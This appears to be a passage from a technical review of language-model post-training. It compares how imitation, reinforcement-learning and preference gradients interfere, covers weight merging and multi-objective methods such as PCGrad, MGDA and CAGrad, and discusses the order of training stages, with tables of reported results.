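| SFT | 44.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5% |
| Both losses trained jointly | 40.1% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% |
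| Plain sum of the two task vectors | 47.8% |
| DoTS | 49.3% |

Adding the two vectors with both coefficients at 1 and no pruning beat either model alone, which suggests that the vectors do not conflict severely. Pruning before the sum added 0.9 points, and leaving it out of the full method lowered the score by only 0.2. Two standard merging methods did much worse, at 37.8% and 14.5%. Since simple addition worked, they probably failed more because of how they alter the vectors than because the vectors conflict.

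Pruning reduced sign conflict sharply, but mostly by removing entries that could conflict. The researchers kept the top 10% of the reinforcement learning vector and counted how many of those entries had the opposite sign in the SFT vector. The share fell from 48.33% with the full SFT vector to 7.1% with only its top 10%. If the locations and signs of the entries in the two vectors were unrelated, a tenth of the reinforcement learning entries would match a nonzero SFT entry and half of those would have opposite signs, which gives 5%.

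The merged model also shows that length is a poor measure of influence. The search produced coefficients of 0.79 for SFT and 1.82 for reinforcement learning, so the SFT part of the merged change was still about 13 times as long as the reinforcement learning part. Yet the merged model outscored both of its sources.

Joint training scored below either method alone, the only result in the table that suggests combining the losses does harm. A single score isn't enough to tell whether the cause was opposing gradients or a badly chosen weight, but a test on Llama-3.1-8B also suggests harm. When the researchers gave harder demonstrations to LUFFY, a method that mixes demonstrations into reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 13.2% to almost zero. An SFT model trained on those demonstrations scored 17.3%, and merging it with a reinforcement learning model that scored 8.6% gave 22.6%.

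The researchers also merged an SFT version and a DPO version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two scored 23.5% and 28.1%, and the merged model scored about 30%. Both had trained on mathematics problems, so the result isn't evidence about raters' tastes either.

### Why reward updates interfere less across tasks

Two other papers from 2026 argue that training on rewards causes less interference than imitation does. Both use verifiable rewards and compare tasks within each method, for example, imitation on mathematics with imitation on code. Neither compares an imitation gradient with a reward gradient.

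Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, start from the fact that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group. Write A_k for the advantage of attempt k, S_k for the gradient of its log-probability, and S̄ for the average of S_k over the G attempts. Then

(1/G) Σ A_k S_k = (1/G) Σ A_k (S_k − S̄)

With two correct and two wrong attempts, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four attempts share a feature, such as numbered steps, the update raises its probability twice and lowers it twice, so the changes cancel. Imitation raises the probability of everything in the demonstration, including features that also appear in demonstrations for other tasks.

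The paper uses this to bound the average dot product between the gradients of tasks i and j. Its absolute value is at most M_i M_j for imitation and V_i V_j for GRPO, where M² bounds the mean squared length of a demonstration's gradient and V² bounds that of S_k − S̄. The proof assumes that these bounds exist, that the two tasks' samples are independent, and that the trainer standardises advantages within each group.

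The researchers measured these quantities on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with 200 examples per task. The table also includes the total parameter changes after training.

| Measurement | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an answer's gradient | about 7.1 | about 0.1 |
| Length after subtracting the group average | – | about 0.01 |
| Cosine between tasks, answer gradients | about 0.1 | about 0.001 |
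| Length of the total parameter change | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Cosine between tasks, total changes | 0.1 to 1 | about 0.00001 |

Two random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in size, so GRPO's total changes on different tasks were as unrelated as random ones. Adding the changes from all four tasks together kept 94% of the single-task models' accuracy for GRPO and 65% for SFT.

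The theory explains these results only in part. A bound on the dot product limits the gradients' lengths but not the angle between them. To explain the angle, Zhu and colleagues treat what remains after the cancellation as independent random vectors. But once weighted by the advantages, the remainder can't be purely random, or the model would learn nothing. If one task rewards S and another rewards F on the same prompts, the cancellation removes what S and F have in common and leaves only their difference, on which the two tasks are exactly opposed. The same applies to DPO, whose coefficients for the chosen and rejected answers also sum to zero.

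A short reward gradient may do less harm to other tasks, but the imitation gradient can also easily outweigh it. If the imitation gradient has length 7.1, the reward gradient has length 0.01, and w = 1, a cosine below about −0.0014 would raise the reward loss. Averaging over a batch would shorten the imitation gradient and move this threshold further from zero.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, offer a different explanation: advantages shrink as the model improves. They prove that the average size of an advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is at most the standard deviation of the reward. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, the average size is exactly 2p(1 − p). It is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. If training converges to a model whose attempts at a prompt all earn the same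 reward, the average goes to zero.

GRPO delays this decline by dividing by the standard deviation. A group with mixed results gives full-size advantages however rare the failures are, and only a group with identical rewards gives none. With 16 attempts per prompt, 81% of groups are still mixed when the success rate is 90%, and 15% when it is 99%.

The contrast with imitation is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes SFT as applying updates of similar size even at convergence. The coefficient stays at 1, but the average gradient shrinks to zero as the model learns to match its demonstrations. The remaining updates are mainly noise from one batch to the next.

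Ren and colleagues added a third method, *rejection fine-tuning*, to separate the effect of the data's source from that of the loss. This method trains the model to imitate its own answers that passed a filter. The table gives the lengths of the parameter changes in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
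| GRPO | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Switching to the model's own answers reduced the size of the change to about a third, even though the loss was still imitation. GRPO's change was smaller by another factor of about three. The total ratio, between 8 and 11, is well below the 30 that Chaohao Yuan and colleagues found and the roughly 250 in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The ratio between the two methods is evidently not fixed and depends heavily on the training settings.

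The paper's measure of conflict multiplies two task vectors entry by entry, keeps the negative products and takes the length of the result. This *conflict norm* grew much more slowly under GRPO. But shorter vectors would give a smaller norm even if their directions were the same, so the norm doesn't separate size from direction.

A perturbation test gives better evidence. Moving an SFT model in a random direction barely affected its accuracy, but moving it the same distance towards its average with a model trained for another task lowered accuracy noticeably. Direction therefore mattered as well as size. The other task may not account for all of the drop, because averaging two models also removes half of what each had learned.

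Another experiment fits the cancellation argument. When the researchers set all negative advantages to zero, so that the advantages no longer summed to zero, the models lost more accuracy after merging than those trained with full GRPO.

### Nearly perpendicular preferences that still conflict

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using four preference datasets and both orders. They updated only about 84 million added parameters, or 1% of the model. During the second stage, they periodically computed the cosine between the current gradient and the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch.

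The last column below gives the change in the earlier objective's reward margin. That margin is β times the increase, relative to the original model, in the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer.

| Dataset | Order | Mean cosine | Change in earlier margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Harmless, then helpful | −0.004 | −24% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Helpful, then harmless | −0.007 | −69% |
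| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 0.000 | −7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | −0.002 | −22% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | −0.003 | +20% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | +0.028 | +98% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | +0.004 | +84% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | −0.001 | +146% |

The gradients were close to perpendicular for both compatible and conflicting objectives. On UltraFeedback, learning honesty also taught the model to follow instructions, and neither training order caused an overall loss. On Anthropic's comparisons, harmlessness training removed more than two thirds of the helpfulness margin, and the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently lost the most. In the second PKU-SafeRLHF run, the average helpfulness margin grew even though the share of helpfulness pairs on which the model improved on the original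 fell from 67.3% to 57.4%.

The researchers conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause, and suggest drift or a difference in the strength of the two signals instead. Drift could do harm because the earlier loss may be near a minimum after the first stage, where its slope is small but its curvature means that movement in almost any direction raises it. However, the distance the parameters move is a poor predictor of harm on its own, because they moved furthest on UltraFeedback, where the earlier objective improved.

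Noise may also have hidden some of the opposition. Suppose two objectives are exactly opposed, but the true gradient makes up only 10% of the squared length of each batch's gradient, and the rest is independent noise. The measured cosine would be about −0.1 rather than −1. If the true gradient made up 1%, the cosine would be about −0.01, which is close to the value for helpfulness followed by harmlessness. The study took only five to eight measurements per run, and it did not compare two batches from the same objective, which would have shown how large the cosine could have been.

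### Measuring the conflict directly

None of these studies measures the angle between an imitation gradient and a human-preference gradient. The closest evidence on preference data comes from Yuan and colleagues (the HyPO group), who tested a range of imitation weights and compared the sizes of the two losses rather than the sizes of their gradients.

Noise would matter in such a measurement, and also in choosing a weight. Hu and colleagues derive the share μ of the update that imitation should have when both gradients are noisy. Let α be the share the trainer would choose without noise, D the squared distance between the two true gradients, and σ_I² and σ_R² the noise variances of the imitation and reward gradients. The share that minimises the expected squared error is

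μ = (αD + σ_R²) / (D + σ_I² + σ_R²)

With α = 0.5, D = 1, σ_I² = 1 and σ_R² = 4, imitation gets 75% of the weight because its gradient is less noisy. A reward signal can therefore lose influence even when the two gradients don't conflict in direction. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero. The researchers consider this defensible for verifiable rewards, but less so for a learned reward model with a systematic bias. Preference training often relies on a learned reward model.

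D is also a poor measure of direction when one gradient is much longer than the other. If their lengths are 1 and 30, D is 841 when they point in the same direction and 961 when they point in opposite directions. A direct test should therefore report lengths and cosines separately.

Such a test could compute each gradient on two separate batches, giving g_P and g_P′ for preferences and g_I and g_I′ for imitation. Independent noise averages out of the dot product between two batches, so g_P·g_P′ estimates the squared length of the true preference gradient. The estimated cosine is then

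g_P·g_I / √((g_P·g_P′)(g_I·g_I′))

and the preference loss should rise under plain gradient descent when w g_P·g_I < −g_P·g_P′. Under Adam, the products would have to include each parameter's factor 1/√v. The most informative data would be prompts on which demonstrators and raters are known to disagree, with measurements repeated through the run, since the imitation gradient may start near zero and grow as the preference loss pulls the model away from the demonstrations.

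## Fixed weights compared with methods that resolve gradient conflict

When two gradients conflict, a trainer can keep adding the losses with fixed weights, or can combine the gradients differently at every step so that neither loss rises. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have argued for years over whether the second approach is worth the extra computation. They disagree in part about which compromises between the losses a weighted sum can reach.

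### What a weighted sum can reach

Write a for the imitation loss and b for the preference loss. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which neither loss can fall without the other rising. *Fixed weighting*, also known as linear scalarization, looks for a point on this front by minimising

w a + (1 − w) b

Here w is a share between 0 and 1, so it corresponds to an imitation weight of w/(1 − w) in the earlier formulas.

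Suppose the front is the curve √a + √b = 1. Substituting a = s² and b = (1 − s)² and setting the slope to zero gives s = 1 − w. The minimum is therefore at a = (1 − w)² and b = w², so a small change in the weight makes a small change in the compromise.

Now suppose the front is a² + b² = 1. At w = 0.5, the balanced point has both losses at 0.71, so the weighted sum is also 0.71. Each end of the curve has one loss at 0 and the other at 1, so the weighted sum there is 0.5. For every w, the minimum is at an end, and it jumps from one end to the other at w = 0.5.

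| w | Minimum on √a + √b = 1 | Minimum on a² + b² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a = 0.56, b = 0.06 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| 0.49 | a = 0.26, b = 0.24 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| 0.51 | a = 0.24, b = 0.26 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| 0.75 | a = 0.06, b = 0.56 | a = 0, b = 1 |

Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin to the last point where it touches the trade-off curve. If the curve bulges towards the origin, that point can be anywhere along it, depending on the line's slope. If the curve bulges away from the origin, the point is at one end, so the result fully favours one objective.

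Other objectives can reach the middle of such a curve. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Weiyu Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes *Tchebycheff scalarization*, which minimises the larger of the two weighted losses, each measured from its best possible value. On a² + b² = 1 with equal weights, it finds the point where a = b. Doubling the weight on a moves the result to a = 0.45 and b = 0.89. The maximum has a kink where the two weighted losses are equal, which slows gradient training, though smoothed versions exist.

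Fixed weights can trace the front for the F/S prompt. The imitation loss and the DPO loss are both convex functions of the log-odds of S, and Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) prove in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that with convex losses, every point on the front corresponds to some choice of weights. This is why the share of S moved smoothly as the imitation weight changed. The same would hold for a model with a separate adjustable score for every answer, because both losses are convex in those scores too. If real training has a non-convex front, the cause must be that answers share parameters and the network can't represent every combination of scores.

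### Three ways to change the update

The methods below all start from the two gradients. For example, if the preference gradient is g_P = (1, 0) and the imitation gradient is g_I = (−2, 2), they are 135 degrees apart, and the imitation gradient is 2.8 times as long. Following their plain average, (−0.5, 1), lowers the imitation loss but raises the preference loss.

*Gradient projection*, or PCGrad, comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When the dot product of the two gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

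g_P′ = g_P − (g_P·g_I / ‖g_I‖²) g_I

g_I′ = g_I − (g_P·g_I / ‖g_P‖²) g_P

In the example, g_P′ is (0.5, 0.5) and g_I′ is (0, 2), and their average is (0.25, 1.25). To first order, both losses now fall. When the dot product is zero or positive, PCGrad leaves the gradients unchanged.

Yu and colleagues argue that gradient conflict does harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes its benefit smaller and the damage to the other loss larger than one would predict from the gradients. They don't argue that conflict is harmful by itself, since averaging the gradients is the right way to lower the average loss.

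The *multiple gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the two gradients:

d = c g_P + (1 − c) g_I, with c = (‖g_I‖² − g_P·g_I) / ‖g_P − g_I‖²

If the formula for c gives a value outside 0 to 1, MGDA uses the nearer endpoint. Among all steps of a given length, a step in the resulting direction makes the smaller of the two improvements as large as possible. In the example, c is 10/13, so the preference gradient, which is the shorter of the two, gets 77% of the weight. The step is (0.31, 0.46), and both losses fall at the same rate.

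*Conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad), from Bo Liu, Xingchao Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays closer to the plain average g₀. It chooses the step d that maximises the smaller improvement, subject to

‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c ‖g₀‖

This c is a constant that the trainer sets. At c = 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows very large, its direction approaches that of MGDA. The solution is

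d = g₀ + c ‖g₀‖ g_λ / ‖g_λ‖

where g_λ is the weighted average of the two gradients that minimises g_λ·g₀ + c ‖g₀‖ ‖g_λ‖. In the example with c = 0.5, g_λ is the preference gradient alone and the step is (0.06, 1). At c = 0.4 the allowed correction is too small, and the preference loss still rises slightly.

| Update | Step | Change in preference loss | Change in imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
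| Plain average | (−0.5, 1) | +0.5 | −3 |
| PCGrad | (0.25, 1.25) | −0.25 | −2 |
| Only the imitation gradient projected | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Only the preference gradient projected | (−0.75, 1.25) | +0.75 | −4 |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.06, 1) | −0.06 | −1.88 |

The changes are first-order estimates per unit of learning rate.

Projecting a single gradient gives priority to the other loss. If the trainer projects only the imitation gradient, the preference loss falls as fast as it would without imitation. If the trainer projects only the preference gradient, the preference loss rises faster than it did under the plain average, because the projection removes the only part of the update that opposed the imitation gradient. PCGrad projects both, but the loss with the longer gradient still improves more, in proportion to squared gradient length (8 to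 1 here). MGDA removes this advantage by giving the longer gradient less weight.

### Where each method leaves the short answer

On the F/S prompt, these differences determine the outcome. The model starts at 10% S, where the imitation loss is lowest. At β = 0.1, DPO alone would take it to 99.98% S. Every share in between is on the Pareto front, because moving either way lowers one loss and raises the other. With exact gradients and equal weights on the two losses, the methods end as follows.

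| Method | Final share of S |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 12% |
| CAGrad, c below 1 | 12% |
| MGDA | 10% |
| PCGrad | just above 10% |
| Only the imitation gradient projected | 99.98% |
| Only the preference gradient projected | about 10% |

MGDA never changes the model, because the imitation gradient is zero at the start and so the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is also zero. PCGrad takes one step towards S and then stops, because the gradients now point in exactly opposite directions and each projection removes the whole gradient. If training had started from a model that already wrote S 99.98% of the time, both methods would have left it close to that rate. The starting model therefore determines the result on this prompt, even though both methods appear neutral.

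Bo Liu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of MGDA and PCGrad, which can stop at any point on the front without the trainer controlling which. Their own method, CAGrad, avoids it when c is below 1, because it then converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary gradient descent does. On the F/S prompt, the correction only shortens each step to 1 − c times its length. CAGrad therefore changes the path of training, but the weights still determine where training ends.

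Yu and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. This is reasonable for networks with millions of parameters, where two gradients are almost never exactly opposed, but the useful parts of the gradients can still nearly cancel on a prompt with a true disagreement about the answer.

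### The multi-task evidence

Early results favoured the new methods. Yu and colleagues, for instance, reported that PCGrad improved performance on multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. Xin and colleagues then asked whether tuned fixed weights would have done as well.

Their main experiment trained one Transformer to translate English into both French and Chinese, using about 41 million French and 26 million Chinese training examples. For fixed weighting, they varied the share of French examples in each batch from 10% to 90%. They compared the resulting trade-off front with five adaptive methods, including PCGrad and MGDA, and tuned the learning rate for all of them. Every adaptive method produced a result on the same front as fixed weighting. In most runs, the weights that the adaptive methods computed barely changed during training, so these methods behaved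 much like fixed weighting, except that the method set the weights instead of a person.

The adaptive methods did worse when Romanian replaced Chinese. The Romanian dataset has only about 600,000 examples, so overfitting matters. Sampling the two languages at rates near 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both, while the adaptive methods settled near equal weights and generalised significantly worse.

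Xin and colleagues also found that poor tuning can create false gains. Searching only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. The extra computation MGDA needs was also better used on a deeper model. MGDA slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8, while a model four times as deep ran at 5.5 steps per second with fixed weights and improved both translations.

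*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) studied fixed weights on four sets of vision tasks, with networks of several widths and depths. Equal weights were rarely the best, even when the goal was the equally weighted average across tasks. Different weights often ranked the same in small and large models, so a trainer can search for weights on a small model. Gradient conflict occurred throughout training and hardly depended on model size or on the weights, so it is a poor guide to choosing weights.

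Yuzheng Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) make the theoretical case against fixed weights in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They analyse a two-layer linear network in which k regression tasks share a hidden layer of q units and each task has its own output. If q is at least k, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model allows, and the Pareto front shrinks to a single point. If q is smaller, the tasks compete and the achievable outcomes form several curved surfaces. A balanced compromise may lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, which no fixed weighting can reach.

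In a test on data from a robot arm, models with a single hidden unit predicted the torque at three joints. The 100,000 models trained with random fixed weights clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where predictions for one or two joints were good at the expense of the rest. Two versions of MGDA reached balanced points in the middle.

For a single hidden unit, the paper shows that fixed weights can reach the whole front exactly when it is possible to flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, since flipping one of them is enough. Fixed weights can therefore fail in this setting only when there are at least three tasks, whereas adding an imitation loss to a preference loss involves two. Recipes that combine imitation with several separate preference objectives could be more exposed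 to this failure.

In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) tested whether fixed weights can match newer adaptive methods. They trained a new model using the weights that an adaptive method had reached late in training, and held those weights constant. The scores below are average changes relative to separate models for each task, and higher is better.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from an adaptive method | Best adaptive method |
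|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, 2 tasks | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecular properties, 11 tasks | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The fixed weights recovered most of the gain over equal weights, but they were less stable. On the molecular data, weights from the adaptive method at its best learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%. The number in the table uses weights from a run with a lower learning rate.

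Gama and Grassi attribute the pattern to interference between tasks, which they measure as the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. This average was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights did well, 0.45 on the harder street-scene problems and 0.3 on the molecular data. The number of tasks may explain much of the difference. If k gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, the cosine with their mean is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. Differences in length lower the average further, so a value of 0.3 with eleven tasks is not evidence that the gradients oppose each other.

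Much of the dispute comes from different baselines. An adaptive method that beats equal weights may only have found better weights, which someone training with two losses can find by trying a few values. With eleven losses, that search takes much more compute, and an adaptive method can find good weights with less compute, even if it reaches no trade-off that fixed weights can't. The remaining disagreement is about model capacity. Yuzheng Hu and colleagues prove that fixed weights fail in some narrow linear networks, while Xin and colleagues found no such failure in large nonlinear ones, and nobody has a theory that covers both.

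### How far this carries over to language models

The translation experiments are the closest to post-training, since they used Transformers trained with an imitation loss on reference translations. Combining imitation and preferences involves only two losses and a large network, so a sweep over fixed weights is a sensible first choice. Any adaptive method should have to beat every fixed weighting in the sweep.

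However, French and Chinese translations never contradict each other. The input specifies the target language, so a large enough network could do both well. Neither more capacity nor resolving gradient conflict settles a disagreement over a single prompt such as F/S. Resolving gradient conflict can help only when the signals are compatible but training has trouble finding a model that fits both.

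A lower translation loss usually means a better translator, but a lower preference loss may not mean better answers, as in the DPO runs where ranking accuracy rose while win rates fell. A method could improve both the imitation and preference losses and still produce a worse chat model. Preference training also tends to stop long before it reaches a Pareto front, so the path of training matters more than in an experiment that runs to convergence. This favours methods such as CAGrad, which change the path.

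These methods have little to remove when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. The most negative average cosine that Bhandari and colleagues measured between preference objectives was −0.007. At that value, projection removes a component less than 1% as long as the gradient, which matters only when one gradient is much longer than the other. If the imitation gradient were 30 times as long as the preference gradient, the same overlap would make the preference loss fall 21% more slowly, and projection would undo that slowdown.

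The methods also need a separate gradient for each loss, which takes extra computation and memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing one extra gradient at two bytes per parameter takes 16 gigabytes.

### Conflicting preference objectives

Two papers from 2026 apply these methods to preference training. Neither includes an imitation loss, but both deal with signals that can disagree about the same answer.

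*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Peter Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to several DPO losses in a method called RACO, which replaces the plain average with a weighted sum that the user specifies. Because the correction might favour the objective with the lower user weight, RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its user weight. If the user weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction shares are 0.3 and 0.7, the capped shares are 0.3 and 0.2, or 60% and 40% after rescaling. The cap has no effect when the whole correction goes to one objective, because rescaling restores its full length.

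RACO converges to stationary points of the user's weighted loss, so in theory the user's weights decide the winner, just as they do under fixed weighting. Any advantage must come from the path training takes, where it stops, or its reaching a different stationary point.

The main test used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. One objective favoured the summary that people rated higher in quality, and the other favoured the shorter one. The two objectives chose opposite winners on 60% of the pairs. On such a pair, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no update can improve both losses. Fixed weights still give a definite target. Weighting quality at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2 has the same effect as training on a pair where 80% of raters prefer the better summary. At β = 0.1, the ideal result is a 14-nat increase in that summary's lead over the shorter one, relative to the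 reference model.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five weightings and compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and another multi-objective method. RACO had the best Pareto front on both models. On Llama, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved brevity.

This overall gain must have come from the pairs on which the two objectives agree. The score for each objective is the average of σ(Δ) over held-out pairs, where Δ is the margin of that objective's winner over its loser. When the objectives choose opposite winners, their scores on that pair are σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), which always add up to 1, so these pairs can't raise the combined score. RACO seems to have learned more from the pairs on which the objectives agree, which is useful but doesn't resolve the conflict on the others.

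A second experiment set helpfulness against harmlessness. With equal weights, a GPT-5.1 judge told to put harmlessness first preferred RACO in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. The percentages are consistent with a test of 166 prompts, in which case results within about eight points of 50% could be due to chance. RACO also had an extra setting to tune, c, which Peter Chen and colleagues set to 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama chat models, 0.7 for the Gemma chat model and 0.8 for the base models. Still, comparing whole fronts is a much stronger design than comparing one adaptive run with an equal-weight run.

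*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) addresses MGDA's bias towards short gradients. When a gradient is short because its loss is nearly at its minimum, MGDA gives most of the weight to the loss with the least room to improve. The new method divides each gradient by its loss, finds the weights that make the average of these scaled gradients shortest, and applies those weights to the original gradients. The ratio of a loss to its gradient's length is a rough estimate of how far the model is from that loss's minimum, so losses that seem further from their minimum get more weight.

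In a two-parameter test problem where both losses share a minimum, the new method came close to it in 265 steps, while equal weights took 1,201. Standard MGDA got stuck. Resolving conflict should help in this case because one point satisfies both losses.

On language models, the new method improved on equal weights by only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points in net win rate (wins minus losses), though it did so on all four objectives for both models tested. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four DPO losses from UltraFeedback, for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best answers in the dataset. The significance tests compared each method with the starting model, not with equal weights, and the study did not try any other fixed weights. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that the four objectives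 overlap heavily and that a large β, here 0.5, can reduce conflict by pulling every objective towards the same reference model.

Their formula would be risky for a mixture of imitation and DPO. It assumes that each loss can fall close to zero, which an imitation loss generally can't when demonstrations vary. In the F/S example, its minimum is 0.33. The weights also depend on the units of each loss. Suppose a 300-token demonstration has a total imitation loss of 420, the DPO loss is 0.69, and the imitation gradient is 30 times as long as the DPO gradient and at right angles to it. Standard MGDA would give imitation 0.1% of the weight and the decoupled version would give it 99.8%, so switching between two methods meant to balance the losses would reverse the winner.

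### Giving the reward priority

*CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation with reinforcement learning for agents that operate phone apps. The agent learns seven groups of apps one after another, and the aim is to learn each group without forgetting the earlier ones. The verifiable rewards come from automatic scoring of the agent's actions.

Their method projects only the imitation gradient. When it opposes the gradient of the GRPO loss, the trainer uses

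g_I′ = g_I − (g_I·g_R / ‖g_R‖²) g_R

where g_R is the GRPO gradient. The reward gradient stays as it is. The researchers chose this order because GRPO alone caused less forgetting than imitation alone, so they treat its gradient as the one to protect.

Projection can protect the reward while barely slowing imitation. When the imitation gradient is 30 times as long as the reward gradient and their cosine is −0.1, the reward loss falls at its full speed and the imitation loss at about 99% of its full speed. But if the gradients are exactly opposed, projection removes the entire imitation gradient, as in the F/S example. The reward's protection is guaranteed for plain gradient steps but not under Adam.

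On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads both text and screenshots, average accuracy per step was 76.9% with imitation alone and 81.5% with GRPO alone. Adding imitation only on prompts where none of the agent's attempts earned the full reward gave 81.9%, and projection raised this to 82.1%. When the method also varied the imitation weight during training, accuracy was 82.2% without projection and 82.3% with it. Projection therefore added 0.1 to 0.2 points, while the full method's score varied by almost 0.3 points across three orderings of the app groups.

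The effect on forgetting looks larger. With projection and a constant weight, accuracy on earlier groups fell by an average of 0.05 points after the agent learned later ones, compared with 0.62 for GRPO alone. But that version also used demonstrations, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to projection.

The design also limits how much the two signals can disagree on a single prompt. Imitation applies only where the agent has failed to earn the full reward, and if all its attempts earn the same reward, GRPO has no gradient on that prompt to conflict with the demonstration. Much of the measured conflict must therefore come from different prompts that change the same parameters. Changing the fixed imitation weight from 0.01 to 1 moved average accuracy by only about 0.3 points, so there may have been little conflict for projection to resolve.

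## The order of training stages

Most developers train on demonstrations first and on preferences afterwards, rather than adding the two losses together, so only one signal changes the parameters at a time. The last stage has an advantage because it can undo the effects of earlier stages, and no later stage follows to undo its effects.

### Why the last stage has an advantage

Suppose DPO at β = 0.1 has raised the share of S on the F/S prompt to 99.98%, and the trainer then runs imitation until its loss stops falling. The model ends at 10% S, the same share it would reach without preference training. If imitation runs first and DPO second, the model ends at 99.98% S.

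A KL penalty makes the two orders less symmetrical. When preference training comes last with β = 1, the penalty stops the model at 25% S. The plain imitation loss has no such penalty, so when imitation comes last, the loss doesn't keep the model near the result of preference training.

The number of steps also matters, because S passes through every value between 10% and 99.98%. Under plain gradient descent on the log-odds with equal learning rates, DPO at β = 0.1 needs about nine times as many steps to raise S from 10% to 50% as imitation needs to lower it from 99.98% to 50%. Adam would remove most of that difference. How far the last stage moves S then depends mostly on the learning rate and when training stops.

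If the stages use different prompts, the damage depends on how much those prompts rely on the same parts of the network. In Ye Yuan's runs, preference training lowered accuracy by 30 points on one unprotected task and by only half a point on another.

Later examples have more influence even within a single stage. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares models trained to imitate successful answers from a reinforcement learning run, either in their original order or shuffled. Training in the original order produced larger gains along the way but also more forgetting. By the end, it led to fewer problems solved within 64 attempts than shuffled training in all six settings.

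### Why imitation usually comes first

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that imitation usually comes first because it is more efficient and rarely breaks. Every token of a demonstration provides a training signal, and in one run, 313 steps of imitation raised the share of tokens predicted correctly from 75.4% to 93.3%. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate a whole answer before it can be scored, and training collapses easily. Imitation also teaches the format that later training relies on. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that when developers skipped imitation on search tasks, reinforcement learning lowered the share of outputs in a valid format.

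Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, measured how much imitation a preference stage needs. They divided fixed totals of between 100 and 20,000 training examples between demonstrations and preference pairs for DPO. They tested summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more examples, a larger share of preference data generally helped. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

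Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and 10,000 preference pairs did not reliably teach it to write out its steps in the required format. First spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. This fits the formula for the ideal outcome, in which an answer that is very rare under the reference model needs a large reward or a small β to become common. Lowering β without demonstrations helped only slightly.

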